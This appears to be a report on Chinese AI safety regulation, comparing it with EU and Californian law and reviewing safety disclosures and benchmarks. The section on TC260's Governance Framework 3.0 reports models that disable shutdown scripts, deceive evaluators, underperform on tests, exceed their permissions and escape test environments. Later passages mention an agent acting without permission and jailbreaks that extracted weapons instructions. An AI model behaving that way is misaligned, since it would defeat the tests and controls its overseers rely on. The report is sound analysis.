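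Sheehan says the overwhelming majority of the work concerns content, because the state wants its censorship system to extend to AI. The security minister, Chen Yixin, has similar priorities. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he listed six major risks from AI and put threats to political, institutional and ideological security first. He also warned about the hacking capabilities of American models.

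Regulators have started to add cybersecurity to the process through individual orders. After a CAC campaign against problems in AI applications, MiniMax had to add safeguards against generating malicious code. Sheehan expects the CAC to add cyber tests to the filing, which would be fairly easy because the procedure already exists. In July 2026, the authorities were also building a safety benchmark for AI models, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The concerns Chen mentions are data leaks and hallucinations, the false statements that models make up.

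If the chatbot produces illegal content after launch, Alibaba must stop it, correct the model (for instance by further training), and report the matter to the authorities. Since September 2025, it has also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

### Companions, ethics committees and agents

The government has added several rules for particular uses of AI, but only some of them are binding.

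| Text | Date | What developers should do | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures | August 2023 | Test and file public services | Binding |
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | Mark AI-generated content | Binding |
| Ethics review measures | April 2026 | Have a committee review projects before they proceed | Binding |
| Agent policy | May 2026 | Detect, block and recover from improper agent behaviour | Policy document |
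| Rules on AI companions | July 2026 | Protect users, especially minors | Binding |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Follow guidance on a wide range of risks | Guidance |
| Agent safety standard | In drafting | Meet minimum requirements for public-facing agents | Binding once in force |

The rules on AI companions apply only to services that offer continuous emotional interaction. Companies may not provide minors with virtual partners or family members, and they must intervene when a user is in danger, for example when someone expresses suicidal thoughts. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) notes that the final version dropped a requirement that a human take over such conversations, which companies would have struggled to meet at scale.

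The ethics review measures apply earlier in development. The industry ministry and nine other institutions issued them on 2 April 2026 for universities, research institutes and companies. Each organisation must set up an ethics committee or pay an outside centre to do the review. An earlier draft required committees only "where conditions permit", but the ministry removed that phrase. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by experts, and the same centre may not carry out both reviews of a project. How demanding the reviews become depends on supporting standards that CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute plan to write.

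The agent policy of 8 May 2026 is a policy document that indicates where regulation is heading, according to Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*. A developer would not break a law merely by ignoring it, although some reports call its contents rules. In it, the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry name "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to The Standard (2026). They want developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour, and users to keep the final decision. On 1 July, TC260 issued security guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026).

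The agent safety standard will have more force. 国家标准委 (2026), the national standards body, ordered it together with 28 other mandatory standards. China Mobile, the electronics standards institute and the national computer emergency centre lead the drafting, and the CAC oversees it. The standard is to cover information leaks, agents that exceed their permissions, misuse of tools, and departures from the user's intent, according to *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026), a telecoms newspaper's report that Xinhua carried. It should also turn broad red lines into testable requirements, which regulators could use to decide what agents to allow on the market. The standard is still being drafted, so Alibaba and Tencent do not have to comply with it for now.

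China has no comprehensive AI law. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that the State Council's 2026 work plan called for faster progress on AI legislation, and a foreign ministry official said in August that research on a broader law was speeding up. But two articles in state media that April had argued that it was too early for one.

### Governance Framework 3.0

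TC260 published the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of the CAC. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) says that research institutes and companies helped draft the framework, but does not name the companies. The framework covers three groups of risk: risks within the technology itself, risks from its use, and wider effects on society, including the possibility that AI escapes human control.

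TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes dangerous model behaviour more specifically than any of the binding rules. Its list of risks inherent in the technology includes models that acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation, bypass their safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide their real capabilities or refuse instructions. TC260 cites reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, and of others that recognised a test and deliberately did worse. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. This last example closely resembles the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, though TC260 does not name the companies involved.

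Deception matters because it undermines the tests that regulators rely on. If a chatbot behaves well only when it detects an evaluation, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) could receive excellent test results for it, and the chatbot could later behave differently with customers.

TC260 also discusses cyberattacks at length. It says AI lets people with little skill carry out complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, and that an agent pursuing a legitimate goal may attack a system on its own. TC260 acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards from open-source models. It warns in the preface that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, which could put the speed and direction of the technology beyond human control.

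The first version, in September 2024, already described a future AI that might copy itself and seek power, and the second, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Version 3.0 adds examples from recent systems and lists other countries' export controls on chips and software as a safety risk. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a single document can cover deceptive models and cut-off chip supplies under the same term.

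The framework is guidance and carries no penalties, so Alibaba could disregard the passage on deceiving evaluators without breaking the law. But in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng calls the framework a yardstick that regulators can use when supervising companies. This gives companies a practical reason to follow it, especially since the CAC also reviews their filings.

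### What triggers a duty

Most duties under Chinese rules begin when a company offers a service. The CAC looks mainly at whether the public uses the service and how it could affect public opinion, and much less at the capability of the underlying model. A developer must therefore make a filing for a weak chatbot with many users, but not for a far stronger model that it keeps to itself. This approach fits open-weight models poorly, because a developer can publish the weights for others to run without offering a service itself.

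The EU AI Act and California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, instead set thresholds by training compute. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic calculations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold based on their capabilities. SB 53 applies above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework.

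A common rule of thumb for training compute is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. One of Alibaba's models is called Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which suggests that 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters are active at a time. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the figure it gave for the earlier Qwen3, the calculation would be:

6 × 95 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

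That is about twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of California's. It relies on an assumed token count, but it is close to Epoch AI's estimate for the largest Chinese training runs, roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, cited in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Alibaba would need to train on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. On those estimates, the largest Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had passed the EU's threshold, but none had reached the one in California's SB 53.

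Compute is an imperfect measure of danger, because a developer that distils a stronger model can reach the same capability with less compute and may stay below the threshold. But a compute threshold, unlike a rule about public services, can cover a model before anyone outside the company uses it.

### Complying without a dangerous-capability evaluation

For the most part, a Chinese lab can satisfy every domestic rule without running a dangerous-capability evaluation. Sheehan says the tests required for the filing "don't include cyber", and the published list of 31 risks contains no test for help with biological or chemical weapons. The refusal test may include some dangerous requests, but it measures whether a model refuses them, not what it could do once someone has removed its refusals.

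The ethics review measures are the most likely exception. A committee could require a dangerous-capability evaluation before approving a project, and experts might insist on one for a high-risk model. But the published accounts of the measures mention no prescribed test, so a lenient committee could approve the same project without an evaluation.

The CAC can also ask for more than its rules require, as it did with MiniMax, so a sensible company might test its model's hacking skills to avoid trouble later. But MiniMax had to add a safeguard, which it could do without measuring the model's capabilities. The agent standard will probably require tests of whether an agent stays within its permissions. Those tests would be relevant to loss of control but would have little relevance to biological weapons.

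This gap may become important soon. ChinaTalk cites a forecast by the American think tank IAPS that around February 2027 a Chinese model will match Claude Mythos, which has strong hacking capabilities. Sheehan expects Beijing to give such a model first to the government and the operators of critical infrastructure, then to selected companies, and only later to the public. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter *Interconnected*, also expects a delay while banks and public services repair their systems. Delaying public release would be a serious precaution, but it depends on someone first finding out what the model can do.

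### How European law reaches Chinese models

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Alibaba therefore comes under the Act when it offers Qwen4-Max to developers in Germany. DeepSeek can come under it without a European office, because the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines count publishing a model for download as placing it on the market.

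All providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Developers who release a model's weights under a genuinely free licence are exempt from the documentation duties and do not need a representative, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary.

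The exemption probably covers Qwen 3.8 27B, which has an Apache 2.0 licence. It probably does not cover Qwen3.8-Max, because that model's licence contains commercial limits of a kind that disqualify a model under the Commission's guidelines.

A model with systemic risk loses the exemption even if anyone may download it. Its developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model (including with adversarial tests), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The EU therefore requires something close to a dangerous-capability evaluation, which China does not. By Epoch AI's estimates, these duties would apply to the largest Chinese models if their developers offered them in the EU.

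Tencent has sometimes excluded Europe from its model licences. The licence for Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model released in November 2024, did not cover the EU, Britain or South Korea. Europeans could still download the model, but Tencent could argue that it had not offered it there. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market despite the exclusion may have to take on the provider's duties.

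On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a model off the market. These powers matter more to Alibaba, which sells cloud services in Germany, than to a start-up that only uploads model weights.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and signatories must write a framework for managing these risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral were among the first to sign, while Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. No Chinese company was on the Commission's August 2025 list of signatories, not even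 the three that had signed the Seoul commitments. It is unclear whether any has joined since. The Act binds any company that offers a model in the EU, whether or not it signs the code.

### Limits on foreign access to the strongest models

In mid-2026 Chinese officials began discussing whether to restrict overseas access to the country's best AI models. The commerce ministry held meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to three unnamed people cited in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. The talks covered closed and open models, including some not yet released. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who may fund start-ups. The article does not name Tencent among the participants.

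The public result came on 16 October, when the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of export controls. Of these, 23 concern AI: six that companies could not export at all and 17 that would need a licence, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*. The licence requirement would apply to a large model's weights and other core technology if the model meets any one of three conditions:

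- its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it is at a leading global level, which the draft explains as a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

These compute and capability triggers, which China's safety rules lack, determine who may receive a model abroad, not how its developer must test it. According to ChinaTalk, Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and Qwen 3.8 Max are large enough to meet the second condition. Tencent's Hy4 preview is too small, though it might qualify through a ranking.

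Exports would also be controlled on the basis of training data. Exports of models trained on China's "core data" would be forbidden, and models trained on "important data" would need a licence, with some exceptions. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) presents the data and size tests as if a model had to meet both. Jincheng Tongda & Neal reads them as separate tests, which would mean that a model of two trillion parameters needs a licence whatever its training data.

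How a model reaches its foreign users matters as much as its size:

| Route abroad | Treatment in the October draft |
|---|---|
| Website, app or API | Outside the controls |
| Chinese developer's own servers abroad | Counts as an export, but could qualify for automatic licensing |
| Weights licensed to a foreign company | Licence needed if the model meets a condition |
| Open-source release | Simplified procedures, such as automatic licensing |
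| Technology already in the public domain | Outside the controls |

The draft would therefore leave most foreign users of Alibaba's cloud service unaffected. It could matter more for future open-weight releases, because Alibaba announced in September that it planned models of five to ten trillion parameters. ChinaTalk also sees an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final, since they would not cover weights already public. A developer rushing to publish might well cut its safety tests short.

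One proposed export ban could push companies to measure dangerous capabilities. It covers AI technology for generating malicious code that passes certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. An exporter would need to know how well its technology performs to tell whether the ban applied. But the ban may be aimed at specialised attack tools, and it is not clear that it would cover a general-purpose model such as Qwen.

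Public comments closed on 15 November, and the controls were still a proposal on 20 November, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). One part already applies. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies with the commerce ministry beforehand, including exports already under way. They must register when they sell such technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control. Akin considers the scope of this duty unsettled too.

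DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the registration for open releases and overseas licensing within a week, according to an account linked to the state broadcaster. The account also said companies could continue their commercial work "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). Foreigners could already use both companies' models (*China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026), so the registrations mainly show that the new procedure need not stop a release.

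Companies have also become more cautious about what they release. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have weaker offensive cyber skills. The timing suggests that the October proposal had some influence. The proposal may also have contributed to Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of Qwen4-Max, although Alibaba also had a commercial reason.

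## Audits of what Chinese developers publish about safety

Chinese developers rarely publish safety test results for their models, and none of the three that signed the Seoul commitments appears to have published the safety framework it promised. Alibaba publishes a little more than Tencent. The audits cover only public information, and Chinese developers also run tests without publishing the results.

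### A count of 857 releases

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, counted the safety results that nine Chinese developers had published for their models: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. It covered 857 releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026. The main figures appear in a Reuters story, The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*:

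- 31 releases (3.6%) had a published safety result for that specific model;
- nine of these (1.1% of the total) had one at or before launch;
- 813 releases (94.9%) had no safety disclosure.

The remaining 13 releases were probably ones for which the developer had made a general statement about safety without giving a specific result.

According to Arab48 (2026), an Arabic-language news site, the researchers listed 741 product models and 116 research models, and recorded each one's release date, licence and whether its weights were available. They then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports. A document counted only if it gave a figure or a substantive finding about a named model. The finding could concern harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A statement that the developer had trained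 or tested the model for safety did not count.

DeepSeek shows how strict this rule is. In a public document about its models and training, the company says it carries out safety evaluations and red-teaming, is developing internal risk management, and uses automatic filters and human reviewers to deal with problems in its data. It also admits that it cannot fully prevent false answers. None of this counts, because the document doesn't tie any test result to a particular model. The rule is reasonable, since an assurance that covers two versions of DeepSeek's model doesn't help a customer choose between them.

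SecurityLab (2026), a Russian cybersecurity news site, reports that 16 of the 31 releases received a result only after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. Nine had a result at launch, and the timing for the other six is unclear. Delays matter most for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall after release.

Two features of the sample could make Chinese developers look worse than they are. It includes research models, which a company may publish alongside a paper without expecting many users. Leaving these out would raise the share of models with a published result to 4.2% at most (31 of 741). The sample also starts in 2021, when few developers anywhere published safety tests. Reasoning models, which have existed only since late 2024, offer a rough check on the effect of that early start. SemiAnalysis found a published result for about 7% of them, twice the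 overall rate, so disclosure may have improved, but from a very low level.

### Alibaba, Tencent and the effect of counting every model

The next table gives SemiAnalysis's figures by company. The row for ByteDance and Baidu is the total for the four large platforms (11 of 540) minus the figures for Alibaba and Tencent.

| Developer | Releases | With a published safety result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
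| Alibaba | 238 | 7 | 2.9% |
| Tencent | 133 | 1 | 0.8% |
| ByteDance and Baidu | 169 | 3 | 1.8% |
| The five start-ups | 317 | 20 | 6.3% |
| All nine | 857 | 31 | 3.6% |

The start-ups' share is about three times that of the large platforms. SemiAnalysis warned against reading such figures as a safety ranking, because companies name and divide their models differently. It did not apply a result for a company's main model to the other sizes and versions.

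This lowers Alibaba's share in particular, because it publishes Qwen in many sizes. Suppose Alibaba releases a generation of Qwen in eight sizes, updates each of them once, and publishes a jailbreak test for the largest model. SemiAnalysis would count one result for 16 releases, or about 6%. A start-up that trained a single model and published the same test would have a share of 100%.

Even on a generous count, Alibaba has probably published no safety result for most of its model families. An exact count would require knowing which Qwen models the seven results belong to. If families averaged eight models, Alibaba's 238 releases would form about 30 families, and the seven results would cover at most about 24% of them. They could cover half only if there were no more than 14 families, with an average of at least 17 models in each.

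There is also a good argument for counting each size separately. Safety training can work less well on small models than on large ones, and many developers build on the small Qwen models because they are cheap to run. Qwen 3.8 27B scored almost as well on general ability as some models many times its size, so Alibaba cannot assume a small model is harmless without testing it separately.

The method affects Tencent's share less, because a single result between 2021 and September 2026 is very little however the 133 releases are grouped. The count ended before November, when Tencent released Hy4 and promised system cards. One specific test result in those cards would double Tencent's total.

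SemiAnalysis did not make the same count for American developers. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or system cards for some of their major models. But they too release small and updated versions, which may not have results of their own, so it would be wrong to compare China's 3.6% with an assumed American figure of nearly 100%. A fair comparison would either apply SemiAnalysis's rules to both countries or cover only each company's most capable models.

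### What the published results cover

Few of the results concern severe risks. SecurityLab reported that, of the nine documents available at launch, four dealt with the model's behaviour and three with its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological misuse. SemiAnalysis found no frontier text model from a major Chinese developer with published tests in all three areas of cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control.

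On 14 August 2026, Zhipu said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu published the model's scores on two tests of hacking skill, CyberGym and ExploitBench, and evaluated it with vetted security partners during the delay.

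Zhipu was right to publish evidence of a dangerous capability before releasing the weights, a step it could not undo. But its restriction was temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can require organisations to register for as long as they like before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. Zhipu also had no published threshold, so outsiders could not tell what result would have led it to delay for longer or withhold the weights.

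American system cards usually contain more about safety than Chinese developers publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test for dangerous capabilities. The companies test "helpful-only" versions of a model, which do not refuse harmful requests, and give them additional tools to improve their performance. These tests measure what the model can do even when the ordinary version would refuse. The three companies also use outside testers and pay people who find weaknesses.

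The Institute's reviewers found little of this kind to assess at Alibaba, although they said it was more open than its peers about "misalignment propensity", a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions. This openness deserves some credit because such findings can embarrass a company, but readers cannot learn from it how much Qwen could help someone planning a cyberattack.

Tencent says it filtered hacking material out of Hy4's training data. Under SemiAnalysis's rules, that statement would count as a result only if Tencent also reported how Hy4 performed on a hacking test. The most useful evidence would be a comparison with a similar model trained on unfiltered data, which would show how much hacking skill the filter removed.

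American system cards also have weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute found that no company it assessed had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. In such a trial, some people attempt a harmful task (or a safe substitute) with the model's help and others without it, and researchers compare how far they get. Almost none of the companies had their safety evaluations independently reviewed. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after the model had been widely used within the company. A system card is therefore mostly a company's account of its own tests, though it gives critics specific claims to check.

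### Tests that companies keep private

Some of the 813 releases without a disclosure almost certainly underwent safety tests, because the filing process for public chatbots includes a refusal test. SemiAnalysis would count the results if developers published them, but developers only have to show them to the regulator.

Developers have also reportedly run tests that the rules do not require. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that DeepSeek evaluated its models for self-replication and offensive cyber skills, both severe risks under Western frameworks, but did not publish the results. The paper also cites a Concordia AI survey in which three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. That share, 23%, is much higher than SemiAnalysis's 3.6% because the survey counts developers, and a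 developer needs only one qualifying publication to be counted, however many models it releases.

Private tests can make a model safer if the company acts on the results. But outsiders cannot check the questions or the pass mark, and they do not learn what the company did after a bad result.

Publishing safety results can make an honest company look worse than a secretive one. DeepSeek reported in its technical papers that jailbreaks succeeded against its model up to three times as often as against comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*. DeepSeek said that a "risk control system" on its own service dealt with the weakness. Researchers at the China Media Project then tried simple jailbreaks on DeepSeek's website and still obtained instructions for making weapons and drugs. They got similar answers from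 Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max. These informal trials did not measure a failure rate, but they give reason to doubt that DeepSeek had solved the problem. Because DeepSeek disclosed the weakness, its claim could be checked against the model's behaviour, a check that a company hiding the same weakness would have avoided.

A test result published at launch is fairly good evidence that the developer tested the model before releasing it, but a missing result is weak evidence that it did not. A missing result also does not show that Alibaba or Tencent broke the AIIA commitments, which call for disclosure of safety measures and potential risks but do not require test scores for each model. The Seoul signatories did promise to publish safety frameworks, so failing to publish one would break that commitment.

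### How many signatories have published a framework

By METR's count in December 2025, eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had published no safety framework, including all three Chinese companies. Zhang and colleagues' findings agree with this count. The Chinese signatories have a worse record than the others, but three companies are too few to show that nationality is the reason.

The Future of Life Institute, which collected material until 3 June 2026, also found that Zhipu had no published framework. The Institute's 2025 table had listed Zhipu's framework as published, and that listing had been the main reason to think that any Chinese signatory had met the requirement. For MiniMax and 01.AI, which the Institute did not grade, the finding by Zhang and colleagues is still the most recent. By the best available count for late 2026, therefore, none of the three has published a framework,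 though this count would miss one published in the second half of the year.

The Institute also found no framework at Alibaba, DeepSeek or the French company Mistral. Of these, only Mistral had promised one.

The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of AI agents on the market, found a safety framework for one of five agents from companies incorporated in China. The survey covers products, and a company may build its agent on another developer's model. Its definition of a framework may also be looser than METR's, which would explain why it found one in China when METR found none. With only five agents, one more agent with a framework would double the share.

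Published frameworks can still be poor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve that existed against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. All twelve did badly at stating how much risk the company would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development.

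The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a red line. In some cases the pledge now depends on what competitors do. Alibaba and Tencent therefore lack safety frameworks that Western companies often have only in outline. But even a vague framework lets readers compare the old version with the new one and see what the company has withdrawn. If Alibaba lowered its internal standards, readers would have no earlier text to compare.

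### The AI Safety Index

In the summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies, including Alibaba's cloud division, Zhipu and DeepSeek, but not Tencent. It chose companies mainly by their models' ranks on the public leaderboard Arena on 11 April 2026, twelve days before Tencent released the preview of Hy3. DeepSeek was outside the top ten on that date, but the Institute kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing in advanced research.

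The index has 37 indicators in six domains. The Institute's staff gathered public documents, benchmark results and news reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Zhipu answered the survey, as did Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not.

Seven outside experts then assigned the grades: Robert Trager of Oxford, Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal, Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Sneha Revanur of the advocacy group Encode, Zeng Yi of Renmin University in Beijing, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Each graded only the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score. An A is worth 4.0 points, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

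| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Zhipu | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
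| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Alibaba and Zhipu are effectively tied in the index, well behind the three leaders but ahead of xAI and Mistral, which failed along with DeepSeek. Because the failing companies are American, European and Chinese, the index does not show that Western developers are consistently more careful than Chinese ones. The industry's weakest domain is "existential safety", which concerns plans for keeping far more capable systems under control. No company received a grade above D+ in it.

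Signing the Seoul commitments made little difference to the grades for safety frameworks. Zhipu, which signed, and Alibaba, which did not, both received a D-. Neither had a framework, but the reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams. xAI had a framework but received only a D, partly because it had no procedure linking its thresholds to decisions about releasing a model.

In the December 2025 edition, Zhipu and DeepSeek each had a D overall and Alibaba had a D-. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's overall grades have since fallen, while Alibaba's has not changed. Alibaba's grade for safety frameworks rose from an F, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. The Institute added two indicators and one reviewer between the editions, so small differences in the grades may not reflect any change at the companies.

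To be fair to companies under different legal systems, the Institute gave reviewers a summary of China's AI rules for each domain. In December the reviewers had praised China's binding requirements on content labels and incident reports, which they thought made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones on some indicators. The summer edition attributes the ratings of Alibaba and Zhipu largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own leadership, but it describes deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity" on existential risk.

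Some indicators partly measure whether a company agrees with the Institute. Companies can gain credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it would be safe. A company could decline to do either for reasons unrelated to how it tests its models. These are two of ten indicators in a single domain, so they cannot explain much of the gap between Alibaba and the leaders.

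Missing information probably accounts for more of it. The Institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that publishes little about them. Alibaba's F for risk assessment reflects how little it gave the reviewers to assess. The company may run no dangerous-capability tests, a thorough but secret programme of them, or something in between.

The current harms domain depends least on what companies choose to publish, because it draws on outside benchmarks and reported incidents. Alibaba and Zhipu each received a C- in it, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind but above Meta and xAI. The reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than they expected, and judged that the company had properly handled an incident in which one of its agents acted without permission. However, several reviewers considered the benchmarks undemanding.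 American companies also lost marks over lawsuits and other documented harms, which may be easier to find in the United States than in China. Still, Alibaba came much closer to OpenAI and Google DeepMind in this domain than in risk assessment, where the reviewers relied on the companies' own reports.

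## Safety tests of Chinese models

Anyone who can run a model can test it without waiting for its developer to publish results, and testers in China, the United States and Britain have done so with many Chinese models. CAICT, which serves the Chinese government, and CAISI, which serves the American one, agree that several Chinese systems refuse harmful tasks less reliably than openly harmful questions, which is an important weakness. Alibaba's Qwen models appear in many of the tests, mostly Chinese and academic ones, but published results for Tencent's models are rare.

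### CAICT's test of coding models

In July 2025 CAICT released safety ratings for 15 open-weight models that write computer code, according to ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Nine were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, four were Zhipu's GLM models and two came from DeepSeek. The testers asked the models to write code from a description, change existing code and explain code. They looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as help with malware.

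CAICT published the full results that November, and AI Safety in China gives the main rates:

- People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes.
- The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced prompt attacks.
- They resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for a malicious purpose.

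CAICT rated the risk of one model as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Most of the results are anonymous, but only four of the 15 models had a rating below medium. At least five of the nine Qwen models from Alibaba, and at least two of the six models from Zhipu and DeepSeek, must therefore have had a medium or high rating.

Anonymity makes the results much less useful. A business choosing between Qwen and GLM cannot tell which is safer, and a developer with a bad result faces no public pressure. CAICT works with the AIIA to recruit companies, and some might stay away if poor scores were published under their names. That is a reasonable excuse for closed models but a weak one for these 15, because their weights were public and CAICT could have tested them without anyone's cooperation.

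CAICT and Ant Group found in a joint test that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes involved sensitive categories. A filter that checks only the final answer could miss such material. CAICT also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content at a 200% higher rate under attack, which would mean three times as often.

### The wider benchmark of 2026

These tests are part of a programme that CAICT began in April 2024. Its AI Safety Benchmark originally covered harmful content, resistance to attacks and the safety of applications, but the results published during 2025 dealt only with hallucinations and coding models. On 10 February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0, which adds frontier safety (deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields), safety in particular industries, such as energy and finance, and the safety of agents.

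The new benchmark's stated scope includes much of what Western dangerous-capability evaluations cover. CAICT's first results of 2026 were narrower. According to AI Safety in China, they covered agents that run on a user's own device, and these agents rarely produced harmful content but often failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

CAICT then invited companies to register for a round of tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. The categories included coding models, AI smartphones and automated tests of agents. They covered only part of version 2.0, and AI Safety in China found it unclear when CAICT would test the frontier risks systematically. A company could therefore earn a certificate for a secure smartphone assistant, and customers might wrongly take the certificate as evidence about deception or weapons risks.

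CAICT's ranking of risks helps explain the order of work. Its November 2025 report gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because the harm seemed unlikely in the near term, though it would be very severe. The report left out chemical, biological and nuclear risks, although CAICT's president had spoken about them in public.

### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI compares developers on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which it describes as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The first edition, for the third quarter of 2025, tracked models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and covered cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* explains that developers' own assessments lack common standards and independent checks, while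 one-off outside tests do not track changes over time.

The platform's Risk Index rises with a model's capability and falls as its safeguards improve. In a simplified example, risk is the model's score for dangerous capability multiplied by the share of harmful requests that get past its safeguards. A model that scores 40 and stops half of those requests has a risk of 20. If its successor scores 60 but stops 70% of them, its risk is 60 × 0.3, or 18, which is slightly lower despite the greater capability. With the old safeguards, the successor's risk would have been 30.

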